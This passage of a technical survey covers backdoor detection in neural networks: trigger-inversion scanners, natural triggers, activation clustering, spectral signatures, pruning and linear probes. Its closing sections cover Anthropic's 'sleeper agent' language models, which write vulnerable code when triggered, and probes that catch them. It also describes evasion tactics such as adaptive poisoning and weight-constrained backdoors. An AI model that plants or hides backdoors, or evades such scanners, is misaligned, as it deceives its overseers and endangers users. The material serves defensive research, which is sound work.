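UNICORN still uses a small mask but lets the scanner choose how to represent the image before applying the mask. Evenly spaced stripes across a whole image change nearly every pixel. If the scanner first rewrites the image as a sum of waves, as some image compression does, the same stripes change only one or two of the numbers describing those waves, so a small mask can cover them.

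The scanner doesn't know in advance which description suits the trigger, so it learns one. It trains a network P that converts the image into a new description and a network Q that converts it back, and it builds the candidate as

x′ = Q((1 − m)·P(x) + m·d)

If P and Q leave the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. The search adjusts P, Q, m and d together to push the model towards the target class. By default, the mask may cover at most 10% of the new description. Q must undo P almost exactly, and the altered image must score at least 0.85 on a standard measure of visual similarity, where identical images score 1.

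A search this flexible could find a transformation that fools the model but is unrelated to the backdoor. UNICORN guards against this by combining activations from two images inside the network. It takes a small share, 10% by default, from an image with the candidate trigger and the rest from a different, clean image. If the candidate has found the backdoor, the combination should still produce the target class. When Wang, Mei and colleagues removed this requirement, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers fell from 94.3% to 64.6% on one architecture. So the requirement helps the search find triggers that work, as well as screening out false candidates.

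In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues call UNICORN robust and cite an average success rate of 95.6% for its reconstructed triggers. That average covers only backdoored models, so it doesn't measure how often the search finds an equally good trigger in a clean one, which a scanner's user needs to know. The 40-model tests in the table are better evidence of this, and in them UNICORN flagged one in 20 clean models.

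### How a feature-space scanner can miss a simple patch

BTI-DBF, a later method, avoids a separate search for every class. It divides the activations into a part that supports correct predictions and a part that doesn't, on the theory that the backdoor must be in the second part. It then trains a generator to alter images so that the first part stays the same and the second changes as much as possible. This works well for many complex triggers. But Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *BAN* that it can miss the sticker-like patches of BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack. They explain that these scanners look for a backdoor that stands out, but a small patch barely changes an image's activations.

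There is a second explanation in the same study. BTI-DBF chooses its mask m by minimising

loss(B(m·a)) − loss(B((1 − m)·a))

where B is now only the final layer and both losses refer to the correct class. The first term rewards a mask that keeps whatever the model needs to be right, and the second rewards leaving out whatever would help. A mask of ones everywhere does well on both counts. It keeps all the activations for the first term and passes only zeros to the second, so the total is low although the mask has separated nothing. Xu and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the mask, much like the one in Neural Cleanse, and the repaired version overcame the problem.

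So the failure was at least partly due to a flaw in one formula. Xu and colleagues also apply their criticism to FeatureRE and UNICORN, but FeatureRE scored 98% on BadNets-style patches, which doesn't fit a general failure to detect them. Still, a scanner that detects complex triggers may miss simple ones, so anyone who adopts a newer scanner should test it on patches too.

Xu and colleagues' scanner, BAN, gets extra evidence by disturbing the model's weights. It multiplies each unit's weights and constant by factors close to 1, chosen to make the model misclassify clean images as often as possible. The errors spread over the classes in a clean model, but many land on the target class in a backdoored one, because the disturbance partly activates the shortcut that the trigger normally uses. The outcome varied a lot between runs, so BAN adds a mask like BTI-DBF's, with the size penalty, and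 keeps only the suspicious part of the activations. On average, its detection success was 9.99% higher than BTI-DBF's, and it was 1.37 times as efficient on CIFAR-10 and 5.11 times as efficient on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

### Searching a list of templates

All of these methods need access to the model's weights or activations, but DeBackdoor only needs to send images to the model and read the class scores. It tries a list of trigger templates, such as patches, blends, filters and warps, instead of learning the trigger's form. For each template, it searches for settings that produce a working trigger. For a patch, these settings are its location, size and pattern. ODSCAN in effect uses only one template, the polygon.

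Without gradients, the scanner has to learn from trial and error, and the attack success rate is a poor guide for that. Suppose a candidate raises the target's probability from 0.10 to 0.30 while the correct class falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The candidate has improved, but the model still outputs the correct class and the success rate is still zero. DeBackdoor therefore takes δ, the target's probability minus that of its strongest rival, and averages

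1 / (1 + e^(−λ·δ))

over a batch of clean images. With λ = 10, the improvement above raises the score from about 0.001 to 0.047. (Popovic and colleagues report that λ = 0.6 worked best. With true probabilities that would keep every score between 0.35 and 0.65, so the scores near 1 that they report must come from a different scale.)

The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and at each step makes a small random change, for example to one pixel or to the position of the patch. It keeps any change that raises the score. Early on it also keeps many changes that lower the score, which helps it escape dead ends, but it keeps fewer of these as the search goes on. For patches and blends, the search takes 10,000 steps, or about a minute per class on one graphics processor for the larger models tested. A traffic-sign model with 43 classes would take about 45 minutes for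 each of those templates.

Popovic and colleagues report excellent results, including a ROC-AUC of 1.00 for warping on all three datasets. But they took the range of settings for the warping template from the paper that introduced the attack, so the scanner started with the right type of warp and only had to find its settings. An attack that warps images in some other way would be a harder test.

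DeBackdoor also ranked every backdoored model above every clean one when the trigger was input-specific noise, even though it searched for a single noise pattern and the attack produces a different one for each image. Popovic and colleagues conclude that models trained on input-specific triggers also learn fixed ones as a by-product. The fixed pattern was much weaker, though, and on CIFAR-10 it scored 75% on average in backdoored models and 16% in clean ones. At the 95% threshold that Popovic and colleagues used for warping, a model that scored 75% would be judged clean. A user with no other models to compare it with wouldn't know to lower the threshold.

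By-products may also explain why DeBackdoor caught all the models with the green-meadow trigger, with no false alarms, while Neural Cleanse caught none. No template on DeBackdoor's list describes a meadow, so the search presumably found another pattern with the same effect. The models in that test all had the same architecture and were trained on 20 ImageNet classes. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software and accept that it too may miss a new attack until someone adds a suitable template.

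### Tests that model no trigger

A scanner can also leave the trigger out of its search. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how far a model's score for each class can be raised above its scores for the others. Before a classifier computes probabilities, it gives each class a raw score. The margin of a class is its raw score minus the highest raw score of any other class. For each class, MM-BD searches over all possible images, including meaningless ones, for the one with the largest margin. It starts from 30 images of random noise, follows the gradient upwards from each, and keeps the best result. It needs no clean images.

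The target class should stand out because the network learns the trigger too well. A planted trigger has some feature that is the same in every poisoned example, while birds vary from photograph to photograph. Suppose a linear model is trained until it scores the assigned label of every training image at least 5 points above any other label. A clean stop sign then scores at least 5 points higher for "stop" than for "speed limit". The same image with the trigger and the false label must score at least 5 points higher for "speed limit" than for "stop". The contributions of image and trigger add up in a linear model, so the trigger alone must shift the difference by at least 10 points, twice the minimum margin for an ordinary image. Deep networks are not linear, so for them this argument only gives a reason to expect a large margin.

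To decide whether the largest margin is too large, MM-BD fits a probability distribution to the margins of all the other classes and computes

p = 1 − H^(K − 1)

where K is the number of classes and H is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below the largest margin. It flags the model if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, H = 0.99 gives p = 0.086 and the model passes, while H = 0.999 gives p = 0.009 and an alarm. The exponent allows for the fact that the largest of many margins is bound to be fairly large, which the Neural Cleanse threshold of 2 ignores. The test does share one weakness with Neural Cleanse. In a two-class model only one other margin remains, and nobody can fit a distribution to a single number.

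On CIFAR-10, the scanner MM-BD found the backdoor and identified the correct target class in 90 to 100% of models when the trigger worked on images of every other class, and in 77 to 90% when it worked on images of only one class. The five triggers tested ranged from a single altered pixel to a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image. MM-BD also flagged 13% of clean models, more than the 5% expected from its threshold. It took 27 seconds per model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse.

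Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 43% of clean CIFAR-10 models in this comparison, but only one clean model in 20 in the UNICORN study. Researchers who propose a new scanner usually run the old ones themselves, and a gap this wide suggests that the models and settings they choose affect the result as much as the method does.

MM-BD also caught ten of ten models with warping triggers and eight of ten with input-specific triggers, without having a template for either. Its success depends on how thoroughly the model has learned the trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues varied the amount of poison in an attack where the poisoned images keep their correct labels, which makes the trigger harder to learn. MM-BD caught all ten models when the attack success rate was 94%, six when it was 65%, and one when it was 11%. The misses at 11% may not matter, but a backdoor that works 65% of the time is still a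 serious risk.

An attacker with full control of training can also keep training the model on the poisoned data while directly reducing the target class's largest margin. Wang, Xiang and colleagues point out that this is slow, because each training step then requires its own search. They also acknowledge that a very unbalanced training set may inflate a margin even without an attack and cause a false alarm. The user would have trouble recognising the false alarm, because MM-BD identifies a suspected target class but doesn't provide a trigger to test.

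## Weaknesses nobody planted and the false alarms they cause

Clean models also have small patterns that force one output. Researchers call these patterns natural triggers, and a scanner that finds one can wrongly report that the model is backdoored.

Some unplanted weaknesses come from strong features of a class. When Liu and colleagues ran trigger inversion on a clean CIFAR-10 model with "deer" as the target, the search produced a pattern that resembled antlers. Suppose the model scores a photograph of a cat at 7 for "cat" and 2 for "deer", and antler-shaped lines add 6 to the "deer" score wherever they appear. Adding the lines raises the "deer" score to 8, so the model labels the cat a deer. Antlers are evidence of a deer, but this model gives them enough weight to override the evidence for a cat.

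Other natural triggers are shortcuts. Training favours any feature that predicts the labels in the training set, even if it has nothing to do with the object. Reese and colleagues give the example of cows that always appear on grass. A model trained on such pictures can learn to count grass as evidence of a cow, and grass may then push other images towards "cow".

### How common they are

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 ordinary models from the internet: 40 image classifiers, 14 text models and two that analyse software. For the image models, they looked for the types of trigger that attackers plant, and accepted one only if it was no larger than the planted version. They found 315 natural triggers in total, with at least one in every model. The best of three existing scanners found 65 of them.

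A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the image, made one ImageNet classifier assign the same class to 93.8% of 50,000 test images. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image. In a text model that classifies film reviews, the single word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

The total of 315 includes some weak cases. One type of trigger replaces half the image with part of a picture from another class. It succeeded 99.95% of the time on average, but a person might also hesitate over such an image. Small patches are better evidence of a weakness in the model. The best patch for each of 20 CIFAR-10 models succeeded on 76 to 96% of images. Warping succeeded only 32% of the time on average, which Tao and colleagues attribute to real photographs not containing such distortions. So a warp that works reliably is probably better evidence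 of tampering than a patch that does.

The training data seems to be the main cause of these weaknesses. Tao and colleagues made four triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. The weakest worked on about half the test images in three of the models, compared with 10% by chance.

### Whether the difference lies in the model

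A universal adversarial perturbation is a faint pattern that an attacker computes for a trained model and that causes errors on images of every class. It may slightly change every pixel, and in its original form it has no particular target class. An adversarial patch also exploits a trained model, but it is small and fully visible, like a sticker. Both rely on weaknesses that training left by accident, whereas a planted trigger works because somebody trained the model to respond to it.

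Planting a trigger gives the attacker more choice over its appearance. *Dangerous Cloaking*, a 2022 paper on object detectors, points out that optimisation determines what an adversarial patch looks like, so the patch tends to be conspicuous. An attacker who plants a trigger can choose an everyday object instead. But planted triggers and adversarial patches can look alike to a defence that examines inputs, and *SentiNet* (2018) tested a single input filter against both.

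Like the behavioural definition given earlier, the one Tao and colleagues propose does not refer to the model's history. It adds only the requirement that people would still classify the altered images as before. If an honest developer and an attacker happened to produce identical weights, a scanner that examines only the model could not tell the two files apart, because they would differ only in their history.

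In practice, planted triggers often behave differently from natural ones. Tao and colleagues tested STRIP, which filters inputs by blending images, on natural patch triggers that worked on every class in 20 ImageNet models. STRIP kept its miss rate below 20% for only three models. They argue that a natural trigger consists of features the model ordinarily uses, so it is hard to distinguish from the same features in the other images. Size is a less reliable way to tell planted and natural triggers apart, as the 22-pixel patch shows.

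Whether a natural trigger counts as a false alarm also depends on why someone is scanning. A company deciding whether a classifier is safe to use should care about any pattern an attacker could exploit. An investigator who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model needs to separate planted triggers from the rest. The attack in *PatchBackdoor* (2023) leaves the model unmodified, so neither would find it by looking for altered weights. The attack adds a specially designed patch to the model's inputs, which makes the model respond to a separate trigger 93 to 99% of the time.

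### TrojAI's experiments

To find candidates for natural weaknesses, the TrojAI test team first selected the clean models that no more than half of the competing teams' best scanners had classified correctly. In the first 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (about 7%) met this condition, and the share ranged from 1 to 14% per round.

The team then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In some rounds, the candidates had received stronger adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors). In round 5, which tested text models, half the candidates had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use.

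These results don't show that the candidates contain natural triggers. Reese and colleagues also say that natural triggers are prevalent in models without adversarial training, such as those in round 2, yet only two of that round's 72 clean models were candidates. The count covers clean models that the best scanners misclassified for any reason, and some of those scanners may already have learned to discount natural triggers.

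A more direct experiment used the traffic-sign models from round 11. For each model, the team optimised patches of several sizes, on the sign or in a corner of the background, and ran each attack from five random starting points. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5 to 15% of it, as did the polygons that TrojAI planted as triggers.

Large patches in the background often worked on both clean and backdoored models, because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches in the background typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign did better, but they succeeded more than 80% of the time only on backdoored models. Many of the patches above 80% had rediscovered the planted behaviour. When the team attacked a class that had a planted trigger, 73% of them led to that trigger's target class. Without the rediscovered triggers, success rates were similar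 on clean and backdoored models. The content of the patch also mattered, since small patches of random noise almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Reese and colleagues conclude from this that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's scores, because planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time. But round 11 had only one candidate among 108 clean models, so it gives little evidence about what causes false alarms. Elsewhere in the report, they say natural weaknesses often led to false alarms.

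The gap in attack success between clean and backdoored models is smaller for object detectors. Reese and colleagues state, without giving the underlying data, that adversarial patches on clean detectors can exceed 50% attack success. Some planted triggers work only if the pattern is very precise, and reconstructed versions of them often reach only 50 to 70%. A success threshold alone can't separate these ranges, so the scanner ODSCAN also uses the detector's confidence in each affected box.

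The test team also looked for shortcuts in a model that identifies facilities in satellite images. It compared the error rate p among n images with some property, such as a certain time of day, with the error rate p′ among n′ images without it:

z = (p − p′) / √(p\*·(1 − p\*)·(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p\* is the error rate for all the images together. With 100 errors in 500 images and 300 errors in 1,000, z is about −4.1. For military facilities, z reached −14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock and −15.5 for a band of longitudes. The team kept the most extreme result from many possible time windows and longitude bands, which exaggerates these scores. The scores show that the model's errors vary with time and place, but not that either property forces a particular output.

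For language models, the chapter on natural trojans tests only planted triggers, so it doesn't estimate how common natural triggers are in clean models. The team measured attention, a weight for how much a model draws on one word while processing another. They compared a clean version of Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) with two backdoored versions, one triggered by the word "thick" and the other by "seriously". On five prompts per trigger, attention to each trigger word was higher in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. In a backdoored Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters), attention to the trigger was also high on the one prompt tested.

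### Comparing a trigger with the difference between two classes

Ex-Ray, the scanner by Liu and colleagues that checks a trigger's features as well as its size, is designed to recognise natural triggers. After another scanner has reconstructed a trigger that makes the model classify, say, cats as birds, Ex-Ray applies symmetric feature differencing to check whether the trigger uses the same internal units that normally separate the two classes.

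Ex-Ray first finds those units. It runs a few clean images of each class, for example ten, through the lower part of the network and records the activations at one layer. Let a be the activations for a cat, b those for a bird, and B the upper part of the network. The scanner looks for the smallest mask M for which

B((1 − M)·a + M·b) = bird

B((1 − M)·b + M·a) = cat

Swapping the selected activations must also swap the predictions. Mask values can lie between 0 and 1, as in Neural Cleanse. The scanner pairs cat and bird images at random because checking every possible pair would be slow.

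It then repeats the search with clean cat images and the same images with the candidate trigger added. The second mask this produces shows which units the trigger acts through.

Ex-Ray compares the masks by taking the smaller of the two values at each unit and adding up the results. It classifies the trigger as natural if this overlap exceeds a set fraction of the smaller mask's total. Suppose the cat–bird mask is (0, 0, 1, 0.2, 0.9) and the trigger's mask is (0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0.6). The overlap is 1.4, which is all of the smaller mask, so the trigger looks natural. If the trigger's mask were (0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0), the overlap would be only 0.1 out of 1.7, and the trigger would look planted.

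The searches are imprecise, so Ex-Ray also tests whether the two masks are interchangeable. If swapping activations with the masks exchanged still gives the intended predictions more than 80% of the time, the trigger counts as natural. Ex-Ray labels a model clean only if all its reconstructed triggers count as natural.

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger in a clean model may hide the cat instead of adding a bird. A search only for ways to turn cats into birds could miss the units that represent the cat, and Ex-Ray would then find little overlap and raise a false alarm.

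Liu and colleagues report that Ex-Ray removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms that the scanner ABS raised on the training models from TrojAI rounds 2 to 4. Missed backdoors rose by 0 to 30%, and overall accuracy improved by 17 to 41%. They had given ABS a loose size limit so that it would miss few backdoors, which also gave Ex-Ray more false alarms to remove. On the test models, adding Ex-Ray raised ABS's ROC-AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3, and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. Ex-Ray added about 95 seconds per model to the 337 seconds that ABS needed.

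Ex-Ray can misjudge a planted trigger that resembles a feature of the target class. Liu and colleagues tested this by cutting triggers from a picture of a dog and planting them in CIFAR-10 models with "dog" as the target. They trained ten models for each trigger size.

| Trigger size (pixels) | Success on clean models | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 39% | 100% |
| 120 | 56% | 100% |
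| 160 | 63% | 80% |
| 200 | 70% | 50% |

The Ex-Ray paper argues that the largest trigger is hardly a meaningful attack, since it already fools clean models 70% of the time. That is reasonable as a measure of what the attacker gains, but the scanner still judged half of the tampered models clean. Ex-Ray detected 75% of the models with a subtler trigger, which resembled a third class but produced activations similar to the target's.

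Ex-Ray could also make the opposite mistake and flag a natural trigger as a planted one. This could happen if a clean model has learned a shortcut that doesn't appear in the few sample images, because the mask that separates the classes may then not include that shortcut.

### When nearly every model is clean

The earlier example of rare backdoors assumed a scanner that never misses one. Suppose instead that a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones, and that a repository holds 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how common backdoors are in public repositories.

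The scanner catches 90 backdoored models and flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. Of its 5,085 alarms, only 90 are right, or 1.8%. In general, if a share r of models has a backdoor, d is the detection rate and a is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·a)

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are correct only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Removing 78% of the false alarms, the low end of Ex-Ray's range, would raise that share to 7.6% with detection still at 90%. For half the alarms to be correct at that detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

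This problem doesn't show up in test collections because about half their models are backdoored. Liu and colleagues used 2,165 backdoored and 2,081 clean models. On that collection, a scanner with the same 90% and 5% rates would raise about 1,949 correct alarms and 104 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be right.

A second scanner with the same error rates could check the flagged models. If its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's, it would also flag 81 of the backdoored models and about 250 of the clean ones, so 24% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But a natural trigger is a real property of the model, so another scanner based on trigger inversion is likely to find it too and repeat the false alarm.

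## Looking for backdoors in internal activations

A scanner that does not reconstruct triggers would probably make different mistakes from one that does, so each could check the other's alarms. Such a scanner could examine the network's activations, since a trigger has to affect them somewhere between input and output. But Gu and colleagues could find the trigger-specific units in their traffic-sign networks only because they had images with the trigger sticker.

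A network has activations only while it processes an input, and a backdoored model may process clean inputs normally. The best-known activation methods therefore need inputs that contain the trigger. If someone poisoned the web images that a company used to train its own model, the company has such inputs, though it doesn't know which ones they are. Someone who receives a finished model usually doesn't have any.

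All the methods in this section also assume some form of latent separability, which means that the backdoor and the model's normal computation occupy different parts of feature space. Some methods only require the overall pattern of activations to differ, while others make the much stronger assumption that particular units are used for the backdoor and little else.

### Activation clustering

A backdoored network puts an ordinary speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker in the same class, but it detects the features of a speed-limit sign in the first and a stop sign plus a sticker in the second. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that the activations should therefore differ even though the output is the same.

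The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it, and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class, the defender compresses these activations to about ten numbers per example and splits the examples into two clusters with k-means. K-means picks two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

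K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a way to tell whether the split indicates poisoning. One clue is the size of the smaller cluster, which held about 15% of the examples in a class with 15% poison. Clean classes usually split more evenly, but two of the ten that Chen and colleagues list split 30 to 70. A warning-sign class with 30% poison split 29 to 71, so size alone would not have identified it as poisoned.

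Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the clusters are. For one example it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the other cluster. With a = 2 and b = 8, the score is 0.75. Clean classes averaged 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes 0.15 or more, but the warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

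The most reliable test also took the most computation. The defender removes one cluster, trains a new model without it, and uses that model to classify the removed examples. If they are poisoned stop signs labelled "speed limit", the new model should classify most of them as stop signs. Chen and colleagues divided the number of removed examples that the new model classified under their existing label by the number it assigned to the most common other class. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

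On handwritten digits with 10% poisoned data, clustering the network's activations sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the separation came mostly from what the network had learned. A person can also inspect the clusters. In a set of film reviews labelled "negative", the most prominent words in the smaller cluster included "good", "fun" and the trigger itself, a made-up signature that the researchers had added to positive reviews.

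### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of splitting the class. They subtract the class's average activations from those of each example, and find the direction v along which the results spread out most. This direction is the top singular vector. The score of an example with activations a is

((a − average) · v)²

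or the squared distance from the average, measured along v. If the poisoned examples lie far from the clean ones, they stretch the class in their own direction, so v points towards them and they get the highest scores.

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The method then removes 1.5 times that many examples from every class, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the network. Because it removes examples even from classes with no poison, it filters a dataset without determining whether anyone poisoned it.

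Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In 14 of their 16 main runs, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after one round of removal. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining.

They also proved a condition under which the scores work. Let ε be the share of poisoned examples, and let σ² be a limit on how much the clean or the poisoned activations vary in any direction. The scores separate the two groups, with less than a share ε of either on the wrong side, if

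(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 24σ apart with 1% poison, since a smaller group has less influence on the direction v. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant, so weaker separation can be enough in practice.

### Two examples with the same clean images

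Suppose a layer has two units, and eight clean images of the target class produce the activations (1, 2), (3, 2), (1, 4), (3, 4), (1, 8), (3, 8), (1, 10) and (3, 10). The second unit's activation varies widely, perhaps because it responds to lighting. The attacker adds two poisoned images.

In the first case, the trigger has a strong effect, and the two poisoned images have activations (12, 5) and (12, 7). The average of all ten images is (4, 6). The squared deviations add up to 168 for the first unit and 82 for the second, so v points along the first unit. Each poisoned image scores (12 − 4)² = 64, and no clean image scores above 9. K-means also puts the two poisoned images in their own cluster.

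If the trigger has a weaker effect, the poisoned activations might be (4, 5) and (4, 7). The average is then (2.4, 6), and the squared deviations add up to 14.4 for the first unit and still 82 for the second. The direction v now points along the second unit, where the poisoned images are close to the average. They score 1 and the clean images score 4 or 16, so removing the highest-scoring images would remove only clean ones. K-means splits the class into five images with low values in the second unit and five with high values, and each cluster contains one poisoned image.

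The two groups are still perfectly separable in the weaker case, because only the poisoned images have a first activation above 3. But someone who doesn't know which images are poisoned has no reason to choose the first activation over the second.

### How often poisoned data separates

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) tested both methods against a range of attacks, using about the lowest share of poison at which each attack still worked well. The table, taken from the study, gives the average share of poisoned images each method found over three runs.

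| Trigger | Clustering, CIFAR-10 | Spectral, CIFAR-10 | Clustering, traffic signs | Spectral, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Blended picture | 66% | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| Pattern made to excite chosen units | 0% | 18% | 99% | 98% |
| Warping | 95% | 87% | 0% | 54% |
| Patch, adaptive attack | 0% | 1% | 0% | 65% |

An attack's poisoned images can separate almost perfectly from clean ones on one dataset and hardly at all on the other, and neither dataset is harder for every attack. Results can also vary between runs. The 66% figure has a standard deviation of 46 points, which is consistent with two runs that found nearly all the poison and one that found none. Spectral signatures also flagged 18 to 50% of the clean traffic-sign images, depending on the attack. An attacker can also design the poison to avoid the separation, as in the last row, where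 some images carry the trigger without the target label.

Evidence on very small triggers is mixed. Guo and colleagues report that poisoned and clean images separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. But when Tran and colleagues used a single-pixel trigger to make a network classify planes as birds, the largest singular value, which measures how far the activations spread along their direction of greatest variation, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. Trigger size alone evidently doesn't determine how far apart the activations of poisoned and clean images are.

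Natural triggers are even harder to detect. Tao and colleagues ran activation clustering on ordinary models, using sets of images with and without natural triggers. The silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets that included triggered images. This fits their view that natural triggers consist of features the model already uses.

The 2022 study argues that defenders should create a separation between poisoned and clean data rather than rely on one appearing by itself. Its method, confusion training, trains the backdoored network further on the suspect data and, with a heavier weight, on a small set of clean images with random wrong labels. The wrong labels destroy the network's ability to recognise ordinary objects but leave the link between the trigger and the target class intact. Any training example that the damaged network still classifies according to its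 label is therefore suspect. Confusion training found at least 94% of the poisoned images in every test and flagged no more than 3.5% of clean ones. It needs the training data as well as some clean images (250 to 2,000 for CIFAR-10), so it doesn't help someone who receives only the finished model either.

### Stimulating one unit at a time

ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, scans a trained model using a few clean images. It varies the activation of one internal unit at a time, keeps the other units in the layer at their normal activations, and records the output. Suppose a unit's activation is normally between 0 and 3. If raising it to 8 makes "speed limit" the top class whatever the image shows, ABS treats the unit as suspicious. It then runs trigger inversion for each of the ten most suspicious units and flags the model if a reconstructed trigger succeeds on more than 88% of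 images. ABS is not a fully independent check on scanners such as Neural Cleanse, because they also rely on trigger inversion.

ABS assumes that one unit, or a small group, carries most of the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues tested this using small white patches as triggers, two architectures (VGG16 and ResNet18) and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and traffic signs). With 11% of the training images poisoned, the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, but ABS classified every model as clean. The triggers it reconstructed worked about as well on clean models as on models trained with 11% or 1.5% of the images poisoned. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor is spread over many units unless the share of poisoned images is very high, such as 50%. The original ABS study lists poison rates of 1%, 9% and 50% but gives only one score per model, so it isn't clear which rate its good results refer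 to.

Qiu and colleagues trained a backdoor into a clean model while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time, and ABS did not detect the backdoor even at a 50% poisoning rate. On ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, the best reconstructed trigger succeeded on 21.8% of images for the backdoored model and 21.2% for the clean one. In both VGG16 tests, the figure was higher for the clean model.

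These tests used only one model per setting, so they show that ABS can fail under ordinary conditions but not how often. On the larger TrojAI collections described earlier, ABS ranked models clearly better than chance in two of the three rounds, even without Ex-Ray.

### Removing units that clean images leave idle

If some units respond only to the trigger, they should be dormant (close to zero) on clean inputs. A defender can find dormant units without having the trigger and switch them off. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran clean images or recordings through a backdoored network, ranked the units of the last convolutional layer by average activation, and removed them one by one, starting with the least active. They stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by 4%.

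Pruning first removed units that were idle on every input, so nothing changed. It then removed units that responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the attack success rate dropped sharply once 68 to 82% of all units were gone. When accuracy had fallen by 4%, the attack success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition model, from 77% to 13% for a speech model, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign model.

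The same researchers then built an attack that puts normal and backdoor behaviour in the same units, so pruning no longer worked well. They responded with fine-pruning, which removes dormant units and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. In the best cases, it cut the attack success rate to 0% while clean accuracy fell by 0.4%.

Fine-pruning did much worse in the later 2022 tests with low poison rates, where it brought the attack success rate below 20% in only three of 20 combinations of attack and dataset. On CIFAR-10, the standard patch attack still succeeded 100% of the time after fine-pruning, which also lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%. The low poison rates may explain these results, since Qiu and colleagues suspect that low rates also spread the backdoor more widely.

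Fine-pruning is a way to repair a model and doesn't show whether the model had a backdoor. A defender without the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they don't know whether they have removed enough units.

### Links between shallow and deep layers

A trigger is often a simple pattern that early layers can already recognise, so the network can choose the target class with little further processing. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021). They measured how strongly the activations of each pair of units rise and fall together over many inputs, and treated strongly correlated units as neighbours. They then used topology, the mathematics of how things connect, to summarise the loops and clusters in the resulting graph. Backdoored models tended to have stronger links between shallow and deep layers.

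This test uses altered clean images, so the defender doesn't need the trigger. But clean models also have links between distant layers, so someone has to use many labelled models to learn a threshold for how strong a link must be to count as suspicious. Some modern architectures also include connections that skip layers, so a threshold learned on one architecture may not suit another.

### Linear probes

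A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. One way to build one is to subtract the average activations of one group of inputs from those of another to get a direction w, then score an input with activations a by w · a. In the weaker case above, the average is (4, 6) for the poisoned images and (2, 6) for the clean ones, so w = (2, 0). The poisoned images score 8 and the clean ones 2 or 6. The probe separates them perfectly, although clustering and spectral signatures both failed, because its direction is computed from labels, while those methods have to estimate a direction without them.

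Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested probes on its "sleeper agents", language models it had deliberately backdoored. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden weaknesses when it gave 2024. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) built these probes without any triggered prompts, using the difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Their scores separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

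Anthropic's researchers caution that this result may depend on how they made the models. They trained each model to switch between two very different behaviours, which may produce an unusually clear internal difference. A backdoor with a subtler effect, or bad behaviour that arose without anyone planting it, might not produce such a clear difference. The probe also detects the backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it can act as a filter while a model is in use but can't show beforehand that the model has no backdoor.

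TrojAI's test team measured how much the planting method matters. Reese and colleagues used 40 of the language models NIST had trained for the April 2024 round. Each model could contain several backdoors, and the team built a separate probe for every backdoor at every layer. An input counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the attacker's text appeared within the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words). To stop the probe from just recognising the trigger's last word, the team also built a version in which the clean prompts ended with that word.

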